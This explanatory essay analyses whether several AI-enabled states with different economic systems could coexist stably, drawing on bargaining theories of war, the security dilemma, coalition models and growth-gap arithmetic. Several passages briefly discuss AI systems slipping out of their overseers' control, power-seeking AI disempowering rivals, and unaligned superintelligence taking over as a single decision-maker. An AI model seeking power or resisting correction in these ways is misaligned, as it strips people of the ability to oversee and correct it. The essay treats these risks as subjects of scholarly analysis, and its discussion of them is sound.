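# A multipolar AI world with different economic systems: stability, treaties and containment

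## Several AI powers with different economies

A multipolar AI world is a possible future in which three or more states have advanced AI and none can impose its will on the rest. A bipolar world has two such powers, as in the Cold War, and a unipolar world has one. In one version of the multipolar world, the states also have very different economies, no common government, and only a short treaty about the dangers they pose to one another.

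The states discussed here are AI-enabled, which means that their economies, administrations and armed forces depend heavily on advanced AI. They differ in their economic systems, the rules on who owns AI and computing capacity, who decides how they are used and who receives the income. A patchwork is a world of such states with different economic systems and no common government. Compute means the specialised chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so it can lose that status within months as better models appear.

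A thin treaty covers only the few matters in which states endanger one another and leaves the rest to each state. It could, for example, require states to stop AI systems at home from breaking into a neighbour's networks. A thick treaty also regulates how members develop AI, use it or share its gains at home, for example through a common tax on AI profits. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it, is harder to classify. It starts as a domestic accident inside one company or ministry, but an uncontrolled system running in one country can do damage in another.

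### Three example economies

Under the first system, private firms own the AI and the state taxes them. The United States leans this way. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI there, according to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of Stanford University's yearly AI Index. The government has still intervened in who can use the technology. In June 2026 it told Anthropic, a leading American developer, to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, and to Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced access to Mythos for institutions in fifteen partner countries. According to Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, the administration also appeared to press OpenAI into limiting its newest model, and later lifted the restrictions on both companies.

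In the second system the state directs AI and investment. China leans towards this system but does not fit it neatly. Its frontier developers must register their models with the state before public release, according to the Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026). Yet it has many competing developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier champions with a changing group of dozens in China. One of them, Z.ai, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). Registration gives Beijing some control over what companies release, but it does not show that the state decides where the money goes. The Gulf monarchies are a clearer case of state-directed investment. Their sovereign wealth funds spent more than $23 billion on AI and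 digital infrastructure in 2025, according to the Atlantic Council.

In the third system, the state owns a share of the AI economy and pays citizens a dividend. No country appears to do this with AI yet. The usual model is Alaska, which pays residents a yearly sum from a fund built on oil wealth. Gulf sovereign wealth funds give the state ownership but generally don't pay citizens a dividend. In Stanford HAI's *A New Economic World Order May Be Based on Sovereign AI* (2026), Alex Pentland proposes that every new company put 10% of its founding shares into a sovereign wealth fund. He argues that founders would have little reason to fight the rule because the shares are worth nothing on the day a company starts. He calculates that thirty years of this policy in the United States would have produced a fund of more than $9 trillion and an income of $3,000 a year for each citizen.

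The second of those figures looks high. Paying $3,000 to roughly 330 million people would cost about $1 trillion a year, or 11% of the fund. A more cautious payout of 5% would give each person about $1,400. The rule would also not cover existing companies, which currently matter most in AI.

Real states mix these systems, but the distinction still matters for a treaty because ownership determines whom a government must command to meet its obligations.

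### Who has what in late 2026

By these definitions the world of late 2026 is not multipolar, and at the very frontier it is closer to unipolar. Since 2023 American developers have built every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single measure of general AI ability compiled by the research institute Epoch AI. The institute reports that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. CAISI (2026) found a similar lag of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April. In late November Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

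The two countries are almost level on other measures. The top American and Chinese models are 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, put the gap at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. He compared scores on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash reached 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, the model outranked the standard version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

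These figures conflict less than they seem to. Lea measures the gap in points and Epoch AI measures it in time, and two points near the top of a test can take months to gain. Users' votes reward answers that people like, which a model can give without being able to do the hardest work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on tests by the British and American governments, placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models in hacking, the skill that most directly affects other states' security. CAISI belongs to the government of one of the two competitors, but Epoch AI does not, and it estimates nearly the same lag. The time lag and the hacking results deserve more weight than the leaderboards in judging whether one state could overpower another.

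The main cause of the lag seems to be a shortage of chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that cheap power cannot make up for the advanced chips and memory that China lacks. Qian also finds little sign that researchers are returning to China. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

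The United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club* from the European Council on Foreign Relations. Middle powers, which are influential states that aren't superpowers, have responded with "sovereign AI" projects. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses the term for strategies that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. Researchers at the Austrian institute oiip define AI sovereignty more strictly, as autonomous control over every layer of the AI value chain. Even the United States doesn't meet that standard, because it depends on chips from Taiwan.

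Most of what governments have built falls well short of the stricter definition. More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed it with dedicated computing capacity, as Samira Gazzane notes in the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). India is offering other countries its Citizen Stack, open-source government services for identity and payments that they can adapt. The research firm Counterpoint ranks Falcon H1, from the United Arab Emirates, first among sovereign language models. Yet most national developers still use chips from the American company Nvidia, according to UDN's *Sovereign AI 發展進入新階段 模型競爭延伸至 AI 基礎建設* (2026).

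Whether this could produce a third power depends on the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives, which Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium". If progress is fast and the premium is large, the United States can ration access and has reason to do so, and a middle power's best protection may be a role in the supply chain that the United States cannot do without. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, draws a harsher conclusion for that case, that a state either owns a frontier system or is at the mercy of those who do. On Leicht's account, the June cut-off was a by-product of a domestic decision about cybersecurity and was not aimed at allies.

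Researchers at oiip take the opposite view, that most states can get all the AI they strategically need without building a frontier model, because openly released models close the gap within months (about four, on Epoch AI's 2026 figures). That delay is harmless in a tax office but may not be for a state that has to defend its networks against the newest models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but is more hopeful about what middle powers could preserve together. The European Council on Foreign Relations proposes a club that would pool the costs of frontier development. If a third power appears, it looks more likely to be a coalition of this kind than a single country.

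### One power or several

Even if several powers emerged, they might not last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a state, a world government or an AI system. The best argument for expecting a singleton is about head starts, and the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have built a small model of it. Their model is about AI systems that seek power for themselves, but much of the logic also applies to states.

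Let A be the time the leader needs to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower a rival, D the time the rival needs to prepare a defence, and L the rival's lag. The leader is ready after A and the rival after L + D, so a single power results whenever

A < L + D.

The inequality favours the leader because a rival that can build its defence just as fast as the leader can build its attack still loses, having started later. With an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that a single winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the probability of a single winner falls to about 0.3%. They provisionally lean towards the first sort of case, partly because cybersecurity research suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little.

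Applied loosely to the present, the model has worrying implications for China. If China's seven-month lag in AI models meant an equal lag in military strength, and a defence took three months (a figure chosen purely for illustration), China would be safe only if a decisive American attack took more than ten months to prepare.

Unlike the systems in the model, states do not start from nothing. Several built nuclear weapons long before the AI race, and a leader would first have to find a way round that defence. The leader would also have to choose to attack. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union, although its arsenal was so small that an attempt might have failed.

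A second argument for a single power is that rival powers would have to preserve their balance through every later generation of AI, while one decisive lead could end it permanently. If the chance of such a lead were 2% a year, the balance would have a 36% chance of surviving fifty years. The argument also has economic support, as analysts at the Tony Blair Institute expect economies of scale to keep frontier development in few hands.

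Predictions of this kind have failed before. Around 1950 Bertrand Russell wrote that, barring something quite unforeseen, the century would end in human extinction, a collapse into barbarism or a single world government, but none of these happened. The yearly risk of catastrophe was not fixed, and arms control and fear of retaliation probably both lowered it. Those who still expect a single power to prevail can answer that weapons technology changed more slowly after the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile than Russell had reason to expect, and that AI may speed it up again.

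Some evidence also suggests that the AI industry is spreading out. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Bego (2026) argues that military demand and the pursuit of sovereign AI may make it harder for one or two actors to dominate. This argument is about the market, however, and there can be many sellers of useful AI while only one or two states are at the frontier.

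The stronger argument for having several powers is safety. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new superintelligent system has a one in ten chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If a single system takes over, humanity has only that one in ten chance. If there are many systems, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and they may protect it by joining coalitions, much as small states do. Similarly, if a single government ruled, nobody outside it would be strong enough to correct its mistakes or resist its abuses.

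The arithmetic works only if the systems go wrong independently, and there is reason to doubt that they would. Qian observes that Chinese and American developers do the first stage of training largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. A flaw from this shared data could appear in all the systems at once, and then having ten systems would be no safer than having one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves acknowledge another problem, that long wars between AI powers could kill human bystanders, but they still tentatively judge several powers safer on balance.

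One contributor to an online forum on AI risk estimates a 17% chance of a unipolar outcome and a 25% chance of a multipolar one. The remaining 58% is the chance of an existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses power. The first two figures each come from multiplying two guesses. The 17% combines a 2/3 chance that the leading project seeks sole dominance with a 1/4 chance that such an attempt avoids catastrophe. The 25% combines a 1/3 chance that the project seeks a multipolar settlement with a 3/4 chance that this attempt avoids catastrophe.

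The guesses depend on strong assumptions. The author expects someone to build superintelligence, with roughly even odds that this happens by the end of 2031, and thinks a state with a lead in it could disable other states' armed forces, including their nuclear arsenals. The author also assumes that states with such an advantage would use it to entrench themselves, and that a race for dominance would leave very little room for safety work.

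These estimates are one person's judgement, and the order of the two non-catastrophic outcomes could easily change. If the 3/4 were 1/2, both would be 17%. Most of the author's multipolar outcomes are not patchworks. One is a single AI project that the nuclear powers run jointly under inspection, which would require a thick treaty. In another, the leader voluntarily gives up its advantage. Only one has rival projects surviving side by side for a time, with mutual threats of sabotage keeping the balance until the rivals agree on a treaty that AI systems enforce.

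## What stability means, and when rivals can keep the peace

Whether rival AI powers could coexist stably depends first on what counts as stability. Writers use the word for at least three conditions: the great powers do not fight a major war, no state disappears through conquest or absorption, and states do not arm against one another at a growing pace. In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), the political scientists Karl Deutsch and David Singer combined the first two. They called a system stable if it kept its essential features, no state came to dominate it, most of its members survived and no large-scale war broke out.

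Rivals can meet some of the three conditions without meeting all of them. The United States and the Soviet Union both survived four decades of the Cold War without fighting a war against each other, but they built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. In 1772 Austria, Prussia and Russia avoided a war among themselves by each taking part of Poland, and by 1795 they had taken the rest. East Germany joined West Germany peacefully in 1990, when the superpowers were already cutting their arsenals, but the East German state and its economic system disappeared.

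A patchwork lasts only if its states survive, so peace among the largest powers is not enough. Those powers could keep the peace by dividing up their neighbours, as happened to Poland.

### Why states fight when war is costly

War is destructive, so two states that could foresee how a war would end would both do better to agree on that outcome without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates this with two players dividing $100. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each player on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and fighting would cause A and B losses equal to shares a and b of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share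 between p − a and p + b.

Neither hostility nor the lack of a world government can explain war by itself, because neither explains why states fail to reach these settlements. Fearon finds two explanations for that failure.

One reason rivals fail to keep the peace is private information. Each state knows things about its own forces and resolve that its rivals cannot see, and it has reason to bluff about them. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia believed that Japan was too weak to attack and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims of strength, and revealing the war plan to prove them could have ruined the plan. States with secret AI capabilities would face the same difficulty. A government that proved it could break into a rival's networks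 would also show the rival which vulnerabilities to fix.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, accepts his conditions as necessary for war but denies that they are sufficient. It compares explaining any single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If that is right, Fearon's theory can identify dangerous circumstances but cannot predict which crisis will end in war.

Private information is also a poor explanation of long wars, as Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem*. After a few years of fighting, both sides usually know each other's strength, yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. Uncertainty about Hitler's aims doesn't explain why Britain fought Germany in 1939 either, since Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of them.

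Fearon's other explanation covers such cases better. In a commitment problem, a bargain would suit both sides now, but one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that the rising state would like to guarantee its good behaviour and the declining state would like to accept, but both know that the guarantee will be worthless later. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could press Austria-Hungary harder in the Balkans, and no promise made in 1914 could have prevented that. A declining state in this position is more afraid of the peace terms it will have to accept later than of an attack.

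Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but that it did not cause the First World War by itself. He considers preventive motives more common in history than the fear of an imminent attack, and cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

### When a declining state attacks

Fearon's model shows how large a loss of power has to be to give a declining state a reason to go to war. Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 every year, and the winner of a war takes all of it from then on. The declining state wins with probability p if it fights now and with a lower probability q if it fights next year or later. Fighting brings it a one-time loss of c. It values next year's income at a fraction d of this year's, so a prize of 1 a year forever is worth 1/(1 − d) today.

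Attacking now is worth

p/(1 − d) − c.

If the declining state waits, the most the rising state can do for it this year is to hand over the whole prize, worth 1. From next year the rising state has no reason to offer more than its rival could then get by fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + d[q/(1 − d) − c].

Peace requires waiting to be at least as good as attacking. Multiplying both expressions by (1 − d) and rearranging gives

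p − dq ≤ (1 − d) + c(1 − d)².

If d = 0.9, c = 1 and p = 0.60, the right-hand side is 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11, so q must be at least 0.49/0.9, or about 0.54, for peace to hold. War is therefore rational for a side whose chance of winning will fall from 60% to below about 54%, even though it loses a whole year's prize by fighting.

Raising the cost of war, c, has little effect at first, because a declining state that waits will still have to accept terms no better than the war it avoided once it is weak. Raising c from 1 to 4 lowers the threshold only from 0.54 to 0.51. But once c reaches 5, attacking is worth at most 0.6 × 10 − 5 = 1. The rising state can match that by handing over a single year's prize, so no loss of power makes an attack rational. A moderate increase in the cost of war would therefore hardly deter a declining state, but the prospect of nuclear war could.

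The threshold also depends on who sets the terms. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands and keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. In Powell's model, the declining state makes the offers. With the same d and p, and a war that permanently destroys a tenth of the prize, the declining state would attack only if its chance of winning fell below about 43%. Real negotiations probably fall somewhere between the two models.

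In both versions, the speed of the shift matters more than its total size. With the first set of numbers, a state that fell from 60% to 40% in one year would attack, but it never would if it lost the same twenty points at two points a year, because each year's concessions could make up for that year's loss. Powell's general result is that war follows when power shifts within one period by more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace.

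Slow differences in economic growth are therefore less dangerous than a sudden military breakthrough. In work discussed by Political Violence at a Glance, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's own decision to arm. The threat of war can deter a state from arming if its rivals can see the programme. Otherwise, the state may arm in secret, and its rivals may attack on suspicion alone.

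*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to AI and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), mainly because of the commitment problem. The conclusion follows if leaders expect superintelligence soon and believe it would give its owner overwhelming military power. The argument is weaker for war between nuclear powers, whose losses could exceed anything they hoped to protect. The essay calls such a war pre-emptive, but in Fearon's terms it would mostly be preventive, because the attacker would fear future weakness rather than an imminent strike.

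A concession can also create a commitment problem if what a state gives up is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. Powell shows that the danger comes from large, sudden shifts in power. If each concession shifts power only slightly, the two sides can keep adjusting the bargain. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a concession would be sure to cause war only if it raised the other side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points or more. This suggests that states could more safely trade modest amounts of chips each year than hand over a frontier AI model all at once.

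Economic systems affect the risk of war through domestic politics. In another of Powell's models, a government may choose a war that is bad for its country because victory would help it stay in office. The motive grows with the share of national income that the governing group can keep for itself, and it disappears if that group has to divide the income equally with its rivals at home. By this logic, who owns the AI matters less than whether rulers who lose office also lose the income from it. A state whose rulers control that income would be more dangerous than one that paid it to citizens by a rule the rulers could not change.

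Even a peaceful arms race can lead to war if it becomes too expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. Powell uses the letter to show that a state may choose one costly attempt to remove a threat over paying for deterrence forever. The United States kept paying, but that choice would be harder if each generation of AI cost more than the last.

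### The security dilemma

In the models above, states understand each other's motives perfectly. Real governments often don't, so purely defensive preparations can look like a threat. Many steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma (Jervis, 1978, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*). Before 1914, Britain wanted a navy strong enough to protect its trade, but such a navy could also seize German ships and colonies. Germany's fleet alarmed Britain even more, because if Germany had gained command of the sea, its army could have invaded Britain.

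Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If attack is easier and all weapons look alike, a state can protect itself only in ways that threaten its neighbours. If defence is easier and the weapons look different, each state can protect itself without alarming the others. If defence is easier but weapons look alike, states may still misread one another, but they have time to correct the mistake. If attack is easier but weapons look different, a peaceful state can signal its intentions by choosing defensive weapons, though it has to spend more to be safe.

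Jervis also separates two senses in which attack can be easier than defence. The first is cost, which depends on whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. This mainly affects arms races. If defence is cheaper, each state can answer its rival's build-up with a smaller one, and the race dies down.

The other sense is whether a state does better by striking first, which matters mainly in crises. In the $100 example, if whoever attacks first wins with probability 75%, striking first is worth $55 to each player, and no split of $100 can give both of them that much. Fearon doubts that the problem often appears in such a pure form. European leaders in 1914 believed in striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks a first-strike advantage usually works by leaving fewer acceptable settlements,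 which makes other causes of war more likely to start one.

Different economic systems can make the security dilemma worse. Jervis argues that states take fewer risks with their security when they would lose more in a defeat, as they would against a state with very different values. A victor with similar institutions might move a border, but one with a rival system might also decide who owns the firms and who receives the income. Such fears can make a government interfere abroad before anyone attacks it. After the Napoleonic Wars, Austria claimed a right to supervise the politics of the Italian states because revolution there could spread. Britain, which was safe on its island, rejected the idea.

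### Where AI falls on each count

Whether AI favours attack or defence depends on whether the weapons are nuclear. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon doubts that artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most valuable tasks at least as well as people) would let a state destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike. He also doubts that it would let the state stop every missile fired in return. Nobody could test such an operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect important systems or change how it delivers its weapons.

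If Fearon is right, defence keeps its most important advantage, the ability to retaliate. But that protects only states that have secure nuclear forces or an ally willing to use its own on their behalf. Most of the middle powers that might form a third AI coalition have no nuclear weapons, so the balance between attack and defence in cyber and conventional war matters more to them. The cybersecurity research that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely on is less reassuring.

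Military AI is hard to tell apart from civilian AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the two are closely integrated and often work identically. An inspector could count missile silos without learning much else about a country, but might have to see military and commercial secrets to learn what a data centre was doing. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognisable, for example with distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. This would leave the weapons in place.

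AI rivalry between nuclear powers therefore seems closest to the case in which defence is easier but offensive and defensive weapons look alike. That should leave time to correct mistakes, if leaders know that defence is easier. Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that their beliefs matter more than the facts. A government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may attack as readily as one that is right.

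Two more contributors disagree about whether a faster AI race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before general AI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do. If so, a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it makes companies and governments neglect safety. Powell's result supports Brundage on the risk of war, since a faster race makes the same shift in power happen in less time. Kreps has a good argument for openness, but states could be more open without going faster.

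### Three or more powers

Most of this reasoning concerns two states. Fearon argues that having several powers can lead rational states to war only by creating a problem of information or commitment, but it can create both.

States have more to guess about in a multipolar world, because the result of a war may depend on whether others join it. More states also see any concession to a rival, and Fearon notes that a leader may fight over a minor issue so that they don't learn that the country will back down. The balance of power may also shift differently with each rival, so a country may be catching up with one while falling behind another.

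Geography can make it impossible for several states to all be secure, even if none wants to expand. Jervis gives the example of Germany, which lay between France and Russia. To hold off both at once, Germany needed to be able to defeat either one quickly, but that ability made it a threat to both. A state with two AI rivals could face the same problem if it had to prepare for both to attack at once.

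But several powers can combine against the strongest. In *The Balance of Power* (1989), Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose worked out when this protects each member. In their model, any coalition with more than half of all resources can defeat the rest and divide what they own. They distinguish two kinds of stable system. No state is eliminated in either, and in the stricter kind no state loses resources.

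A state survives in the model if it is essential, meaning that at least one winning coalition would lose without it. Suppose four states hold 30, 30, 30 and 10% of the resources. Any two of the larger states have a majority, so no coalition needs the smallest, and the others can eliminate it. Now suppose the shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10%. The three weaker states together have 60%, but without the smallest they have only 50%, which is not a majority. The state with 10% is now essential, although it is no stronger than before. The others have reason to preserve it because they may need it against the largest.

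If there are three states and none has more than half the total, any two can defeat the third, so all three are essential even if their shares are 45, 35 and 20%. With two unequal states, nothing protects the weaker one. On this theory, a third power of even modest size could greatly help a patchwork survive.

The protection fails as soon as one state passes half. The United States and China have about 90% of supercomputing capacity, so the larger of the two must already hold at least 45%. But computing capacity is not the same as military power, and the model leaves out the damage war does to the winner. A state with a majority is much less dangerous than the model implies if it can win only by losing several cities.

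Coalitions also have to form in time, and each member would prefer that the others do the fighting, which political scientists call buck-passing. Suppose every threatened state gains 3 if a rival's breakout (a secret or sudden breach of a treaty) is stopped, and any state that acts to stop it loses 2. A single threatened state would act, for a net gain of 1. With two, each would rather wait for the other. If each chooses at random, with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between acting and waiting, each acts a third of the time, and nobody acts in 44% of cases. With three threatened states, that figure rises to 54%. The states could avoid the problem by agreeing beforehand on who has to act, if the chosen state could be trusted to do it.

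Technology affects whether states have time to form a coalition once a war starts. Jervis argues that if attack is easier than defense and wars are short, states have to find their allies in peacetime. They then tend to split into two hostile camps, and a world with several powers begins to behave like one with two.

### Are two powers safer than many?

In the 1960s, political scientists disagreed about whether a world with more powers was safer. Deutsch and Singer thought it was. They argued that a state with four great rivals gives each, on average, only a quarter of the attention it would give a single rival. States that oppose each other on one issue may need each other on the next, which discourages lasting hostility.

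Dividing attention among more rivals does not by itself lower the total risk of war. Two powers form one pair that could go to war, and five form ten. Each of the five divides its attention among four rivals. If the risk in each pair fell in proportion, to a quarter, the total risk would still be two and a half times as high as with two powers. Deutsch and Singer therefore also had to assume that a dispute cannot grow into war unless it takes up some minimum share of a state's attention. They admitted that a system with many powers might still break down in the long run.

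Kenneth Waltz argued instead, in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), that a world with two superpowers is more stable than one with several great powers. Each superpower knows its main rival and cannot rely on anyone else to balance against it. Each is also much stronger than its allies, so it can lose one without panic and need not follow one into war. With several great powers, alliances matter more. In 1914 they drew one power after another into a war that began in the Balkans. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that someone else would stop Germany.

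Both sides could point to long periods of peace. Waltz could cite almost twenty years without a war between the superpowers, which eventually became more than forty. Supporters of Deutsch and Singer could cite the century after 1815, when Europe had about five great powers, which fought several smaller wars with each other but no general war. In *Alliance Aggregation and the Onset of War, 1815–1945* (1968), Singer and Melvin Small tested whether war became more common as alliances tied more states into blocs. They found that it did in the twentieth century, but that in the nineteenth century war became less common as this happened.

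The Cold War is also the only modern case of two dominant powers, and both had nuclear weapons for almost all of it, so historians cannot separate the effect of having two powers from the effect of the bomb. The period was not peaceful for everyone, since the wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people. The nineteenth-century powers had no weapon that could destroy a rival's cities in an hour, so their record is a poor guide to how several nuclear-armed AI powers would behave. Neither period shows how AI powers would behave if only some of them had nuclear weapons.

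## Whether unlike economic systems can coexist when AI drives growth

The United States and the Soviet Union kept opposite economic systems through four decades of rivalry, and neither grew so fast that the other had to imitate it or submit within a few years. AI could make one country grow that much faster than another. The argument that different systems could not then coexist assumes that AI makes a country's growth depend on how freely its economic system lets machines replace people, that faster growth becomes military power, and that countries with slower systems must then copy the fastest one or fall under its control.

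In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect states that rely on people for defence, regulation or economic development to lose ground to states that give more of this work to AI. If some countries give up part of the gains to keep people in charge, the strongest economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence. The paper cites MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". A patchwork of economic systems could end without any war, because every government would adopt the same system to keep up.

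### Whether growth depends on replacing people

A human expert takes years to train, but a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards for human workers, while AI carries few equivalent costs. A country that protects human jobs or requires human approval for important decisions therefore gives up some growth, and the amount depends on what else limits its economy.

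Suppose AI works 100 times as fast as people, and two countries differ only in how much work they reserve for human judgement. In a country that reserves 5%, a job takes 0.05 + 0.95/100 of its former time, so work goes about 17 times as fast. In a country that reserves 1%, it goes about 50 times as fast. Now suppose that in both countries AI cannot speed up another 20% of the work, such as construction and laboratory experiments. Work then goes only 3.9 times as fast in the first country and 4.6 times as fast in the second, so the country that reserves less is only 18% faster.

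In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to speed up mathematics far more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Human oversight should therefore slow growth only a little while physical work is the bottleneck, but much more if robots remove that bottleneck.

The American research institute RAND gives a more modest estimate. Its simulations for 2025 to 2045 suggest that adopting AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could raise annual growth by 3.8 percentage points. If two equally large economies were growing at 2% a year and only one gained the full 3.8 points, it would be 1.4 times as large as the other after ten years.

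The rules on who receives the income can also affect growth. If machines can build more machines without human labour, a country's growth rate is roughly the share of output it reinvests times the yearly output of each unit of machinery. If each unit yields 2.5 units of output a year, a state that reinvests 60% of its output grows by 150% a year, while one that reinvests 40% and pays the rest to its citizens grows by 100%. Citizens of the faster state would start with a third less to spend but overtake the others in less than two years. The slower state could quite easily catch up by cutting its dividend for a while, and it would still own the machines in common.

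A state that grew slowly because it insisted on human judges, doctors or officials could catch up only by dropping that requirement. Private, state-directed and dividend-paying economies could all automate at the same speed, so pressure to keep up would threaten limits on automation more than it would threaten any form of ownership.

People who depend on a public dividend from AI may lose the power to defend it, even if no foreign rival puts pressure on their government. Kulveit and colleagues compare states that live on AI profits to oil states, which can ignore their citizens because they don't need their taxes.

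The freest system may not stay the fastest. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the workers threatened by AI today are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Jedlička thinks the European Union's social protections may help it absorb job losses with less conflict, and that the Chinese Communist Party can control both the use of AI and public discussion of it. He expects the American, European and Chinese paths to keep diverging. But his historical cases are weak evidence that resistance would slow AI for long, since he concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

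### What a growth gap does in ten years

If two economies start equal and grow at yearly rates g and h, the ratio between them after n years is ((1 + g)/(1 + h))ⁿ. The same proportional difference between g and h has little effect at today's growth rates but an enormous effect at the rates some forecasters expect from AI.

| Yearly growth, faster and slower state | Output ratio after ten years | Slower state's share of joint output after one year | Slower state's share after ten years | Years until the ratio reaches 3 |
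|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 2% | 1.10 | 49.8% | 48% | 113 |
| 30% and 20% | 2.2 | 48% | 31% | 14 |
| 150% and 100% | 9.3 | 44% | 10% | 5 |
| 200% and 100% | 58 | 40% | 2% | 3 |

The last column matters because a slower-growing state can spend a larger share of its output on its armed forces, as the Soviet Union did for decades against a much larger American economy. A state willing to spend three times its rival's share can match the rival's military spending until the rival's economy is three times as large. If the two economies start at the same size, that takes more than a century when the rival grows at 3% a year and the slower state at 2%. At 150% and 100%, it takes five years, which is less time than many weapons take to develop.

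The essay *Introducing Plan A* (2026) warns that if America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America's could become nine times as large, and America could then easily crush China. Growth that fast is very speculative. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth "explosive" once world output rises by more than 30% a year, a rate no large economy has ever sustained. He notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years.

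### From output to war

Fearon's condition for preventive war shows when such a gap would become dangerous. This example assumes that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined output, so two equal states each start at 0.50. As before, next year's income is worth 0.9 of this year's (d), and a war costs one year's prize (c). The slower-growing state then has reason to attack if it expects its chance to fall below (0.50 − 0.11)/0.9, or about 0.43, within a year. If its output grows by 100% while its rival's grows by 150%, its chance falls to 0.44, just above the threshold, and peace holds. If its rival's output grows by 200% instead, its chance falls to 0.40, and it would do better to attack.

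With constant growth rates, the first year is the most dangerous. If one state's economy grows 150% a year and the other's grows 100%, the slower state's share of joint output falls by 5.6 percentage points in the first year and by less in every year after that. If the slower state has no reason to attack at the start, it never gains one, although it ends the decade with a tenth of joint output. On these assumptions, a steady gap is more likely to end in peaceful dependence than in war. A sudden acceleration is more dangerous because the slower state loses several years' worth of share in a single year.

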